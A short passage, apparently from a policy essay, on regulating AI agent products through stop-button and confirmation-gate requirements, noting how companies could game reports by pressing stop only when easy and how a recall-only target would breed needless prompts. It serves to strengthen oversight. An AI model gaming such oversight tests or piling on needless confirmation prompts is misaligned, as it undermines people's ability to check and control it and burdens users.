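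Box-ticking is harder to prevent. A company that has to report 299 successful presses of a stop button can do them all during flight searches, when stopping is easy. Hiring an outside firm doesn't solve this, as PricewaterhouseCoopers' favourable assessment of Facebook shows. Regulators could require some presses during payments, buy ordinary accounts for surprise tests, and publish failures as well as passes.

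A badly chosen rule could also make a product less safe. For example, a target for gate recall alone would encourage needless prompts. A better rule would require the company to plant errors among the prompts and report how many its customers catch. Regulators would have to decide what score is good enough, and experiments so far suggest that many products would score poorly.
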